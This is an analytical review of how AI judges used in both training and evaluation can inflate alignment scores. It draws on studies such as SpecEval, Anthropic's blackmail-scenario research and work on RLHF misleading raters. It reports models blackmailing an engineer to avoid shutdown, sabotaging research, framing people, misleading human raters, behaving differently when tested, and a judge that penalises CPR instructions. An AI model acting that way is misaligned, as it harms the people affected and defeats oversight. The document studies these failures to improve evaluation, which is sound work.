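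In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) deliberately used the developer's own model as the judge. They argue that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules according to that judge. Anthropic's models scored 82%, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Any favouritism would probably have raised these scores, so a low score is much stronger evidence than a high one.

Averaging judges from all three companies gave similar results, but the judges could still make the same mistakes. One OpenAI rule required the assistant to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. The judges marked responses that explained how to perform CPR as violations. A model trained with such a judge as the reward would learn to withhold the instructions, and its score for preventing harm would go up.

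Researchers who use judges for both training and evaluation can at least check the evaluation judge against people. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), the three authors rated 150 responses without knowing the model, the training step or the judge's score. The judge's ranking had an average correlation of 0.83 with theirs, about the same as their rankings had with one another. But they deliberately chose responses with a wide range of judge scores, which tends to raise a correlation.

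In *SpecAlign* (2026), the training labels were checked by two doctoral students and by GPT-5.2, which had no part in generating the data. In the paper's test of compliance with a specification, though, the human evaluators saw the judge's scores and said whether they agreed. People who see a score first may be inclined to accept it, so a blind check is stronger.

### Training on the test, and training on something else

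The most informative published case concerns the situations in a test more than its grader. Anthropic had found that its models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds evidence that the engineer is having an affair, which it could use as blackmail. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's summary of the research that followed, reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs.

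*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The team first generated tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the test and used a language-model judge to keep only transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptation. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of these reduced its average rate of misconduct on three tests (blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime) from 22% to 15%. Filtering with the preference model from Anthropic's ordinary training instead of the judge worked even less well. The team thinks that this preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging proper behaviour in such situations.

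Responses that also explained the assistant's values worked much better, reducing the rate to about 3%. A larger dataset of 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words) reduced it to about 1%. But training on these scenarios did not reduce misconduct in a separate automated assessment that covered a broader range of situations.

The team then tried data in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. With 3 million tokens of this data, Sonnet 4 did as well on the three tests as it had with 85 million tokens of near-copies, and it had the best overall result on the separate assessment. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also generalized. In one experiment, it reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

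The separate assessment is a held-out check because its situations differ from those used in training. A model should improve on it if it has learned something general about good conduct, but will gain little if it has only learned to refuse blackmail. The blackmail test is likewise a held-out check for a model trained on the advice data, but not for one trained on the near-copies.

Two models can therefore have the same score for different reasons. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios resembling it, and the later models had not. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5. Those two models differ in other ways too, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are cleaner evidence.

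Even a held-out test becomes less reliable if a team keeps consulting it. Kutasov and colleagues compared many datasets by their results on the three tests, and they call this iteration one of the most important parts of their work. The winning dataset's low rate is probably due in small part to luck, as with the best of sixteen translations. The separate assessment is less affected, provided the team did not also use it to choose the winner.

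The assessment also may not be independent of the scorer. Claude drafted the advice and rewrote it to fit the constitution, and without the final rewrite the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%. If a Claude model also graded the assessment, the same mistaken idea of good conduct could affect both the training data and the grades. This could matter a lot for honesty or fairness, but it hardly matters for blackmail, since a threatening email is easy to recognise.

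### Reusing a test and reusing a scorer

A reused test can cover an unrepresentative set of situations even if its verdicts are correct, while a reused scorer can be wrong even when the situations are representative. In a made-up example, a trained model breaks a rule in 1% of situations like those in its training and in 20% of others, and the judge that supplied the reward misses half of all violations.

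| Situations in the test | Violations found by the training judge | Violations found by an accurate, independent grader |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 0.5% | 1% |
| Different from training | 10% | 20% |

Testing in new situations reveals much of the problem here, but half of it stays hidden unless the grader changes too. Changing only the grader would have given a reassuring figure of 1%. Most of the translation experiments tested on new sentences, so their main weakness was using the same scorer for training and measurement. An alignment test can easily reuse both the training situations and the grader.

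### One rule among fifty-seven

How a judge receives its rules also affects its verdicts. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six language models 500 conversations and 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec. Each judge saw the rules one at a time and, separately, all together, with every call repeated five times.

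The judges generally found fewer violations when given all the rules at once than when given one rule at a time. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules had significantly different violation rates in the two settings, nearly always lower with the full set. In one conversation, an assistant told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but none when given all 57 rules. In another example from Liao and colleagues, an assistant urged a "buzzed" passenger to take the wheel from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B found a violation only when given the rule about illicit behaviour by itself.

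Many of the largest changes concerned style, such as being concise or warm, where leniency may be harmless. But all six judges were also less likely to flag violations of a rule against pursuing goals other than those the model was given.

Liao and colleagues also report how often a judge's verdict on the whole set conflicts with its separate verdicts. The conflict rate rose from roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Some of that rise is simple arithmetic. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of compliant responses on each rule, independently, then 57 separate calls will produce at least one false alarm in

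1 − 0.98⁵⁷ ≈ 68%

of fully compliant conversations. With two rules the figure is only 4%. The comparison of violation rates for individual rules doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence of leniency. Neither measure shows which verdict was right, because a judge may be too strict when it sees one rule alone.

Telling the judges to go through every rule before giving a final verdict made three of them more consistent and two less so. Training Gemma-4-31B to match its own separate verdicts reduced its conflict rate from 71% to 38%. Adding explicit priorities and exceptions to the rules also improved consistency. Where these measures improved consistency, the study does not show that they also made the verdicts more accurate.

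Liao and colleagues also did not train a model on a lenient judge, so the effect of doing so can only be inferred. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of its responses. A judge given only that rule catches 8 of every 10 violations, but the same judge given the full set of rules catches only 4 of those 8. If training with the full-set judge removes all the violations it catches and no others, that judge will report a rate of 0% while the true rate is 6%. The judge given only the single rule would still find violations in 4% of responses.

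Test results can also mislead when the scorer is given different rules in training and testing. Constitutional AI rewarded responses under one principle at a time, while OpenAI gives its evaluation grader the full specification. In the example, moving from the single rule to the full set would lower the reported violation rate from 8% to 4% with no change in the model. OpenAI's rubric directs the grader to the clause being tested, which may well reduce this effect, but the reduction still needs to be measured.

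### Where the comparison with translation breaks down

A specification can leave the task itself open, whereas translators mostly agree on the task even though they often disagree about how serious an error is. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* reports a test of 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution on 5,000 real conversations. For 20 of the rules, the language models used as judges disagreed in more than half of the conversations. People might disagree less, but more ratings can't settle what a rule means if its authors haven't decided. In the CPR example, someone at OpenAI has to say whether the wording or the purpose comes first.

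Averages are also less useful when the worst failures are rare. A translation system with a slightly better average is usually better overall. But a model that gives dangerous help in one conversation out of 10,000 has a nearly perfect average, and a test of 596 prompts would miss the failure 94% of the time, even if its prompts were typical conversations. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would take about 30,000 prompts. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of good responses would then produce about 300 false alarms alongside three real failures, so people would have to read every flagged response. The human sample of 400 outputs that works well for an average is far too small to find such rare failures reliably.

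Auditors therefore search for failures. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* splits Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's specification into 197, then uses an automated agent to pressure the model over several turns. This can find failures that random prompts miss, but the share of attempts that cause a failure isn't the failure rate that ordinary users will experience.

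Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Every grader, even a careful human, would then be misled, because the responses in the test are good but not typical of the model. Kutasov and colleagues reduced one form of this risk by using models pretrained before the blackmail scenario was published. Even so, Sonnet 4 behaved considerably better in one sabotage test when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name, so small details of a test can evidently change the result.

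### People as the optimised scorer

Human ratings are the usual alternative to testing a model with the same scorer that trained it, but training can exploit human raters' weaknesses too. A reward model can learn people's mistakes, so a language model trained on it may get better at producing answers that only look right.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about long stories and with programming problems, all of which had known answers. After the models were trained, people accepted their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. People also accepted more of the wrong answers. They had three minutes for each story question, and the average story, at about 5,000 tokens, was longer than most people can read in that time.

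Later work casts serious doubt on the size of this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found from the code that the reward models had never received the stories. The model being trained saw only the beginning of each story, which was too little to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. It therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the best it could do was sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the problem disappeared.

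The replication repeated only one of the three experiments and did not collect new human ratings. It also accepts that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Together, the two studies give no reliable estimate of how often this happens in ordinary training. But they do suggest that human raters need enough time and material to establish whether an answer is true, because quick approval ratings are too similar to the reward to be a good test of it.

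### Whether a shared judge is acceptable during development

A development team may need to compare hundreds of versions of a model, and a shared judge can do this overnight. If the score doesn't rise, training has probably failed, and the team has found this out with little effort. If the judge is equally harsh on every version, its harshness doesn't affect the comparison. Using the same reading of the specification in training and testing also helps, because a low score then points to a failure of training rather than a disagreement about what the specification means.

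As in translation, though, training can increase whatever the judge overrates, and the team adds to this effect by keeping the versions that score best. In their survey of training with little human supervision, Yang and colleagues warn that models and evaluators may adapt to each other while results on independent criteria stagnate or decline. Kutasov and colleagues raise the related concern that training directly on a test can make misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer.

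A shared scorer seems acceptable for finding broken training runs and rejecting clearly worse versions, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two good versions or deciding that a model is safe to release. A team that relies on one should schedule independent checks in advance, since the shared score may give no sign that they are needed. It should also keep at least one set of test situations and one grader out of daily use.

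### What a report should disclose

Readers can only judge a compliance score if they know how the developer produced it. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, proposes that the system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model, should report an evaluation for every behaviour in the specification or explain why there is none. Chan also asks for results after release and accounts of serious violations. The evidence on shared scorers suggests some more specific items:

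- the grader's exact version and instructions, including whether it saw one rule or the whole specification
- whether that grader, a related model or a reward model trained on its verdicts also gave rewards, wrote or filtered training data, or helped choose the final version
- which version of the specification the developer used in training and which in grading
- how closely the test situations resemble the training data, and how often the team used the results to choose between versions
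- how many of the final model's responses people checked, who those people were, how the team drew the sample, and whether the raters knew the judge's verdict
- results for each rule, with the number of trials and every serious failure, as well as the average

Some of this information is missing even when a developer publishes a lot. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) notes that outsiders don't know which version of its Model Spec OpenAI used to train a given model.

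Chan recognises that developers will want to keep some training methods secret, for commercial reasons or to avoid helping attackers. Most of the list should be compatible with that. For example, a developer can state that the evaluation judge also supplied the reward without revealing how the training worked.

Chan warns that publishing scores could also tempt developers to make their specifications vaguer, because a vague rule is easier to satisfy. If a developer publishes results for each rule and keeps old versions of the specification available, readers can at least see whether a score improved after the rule's wording changed.
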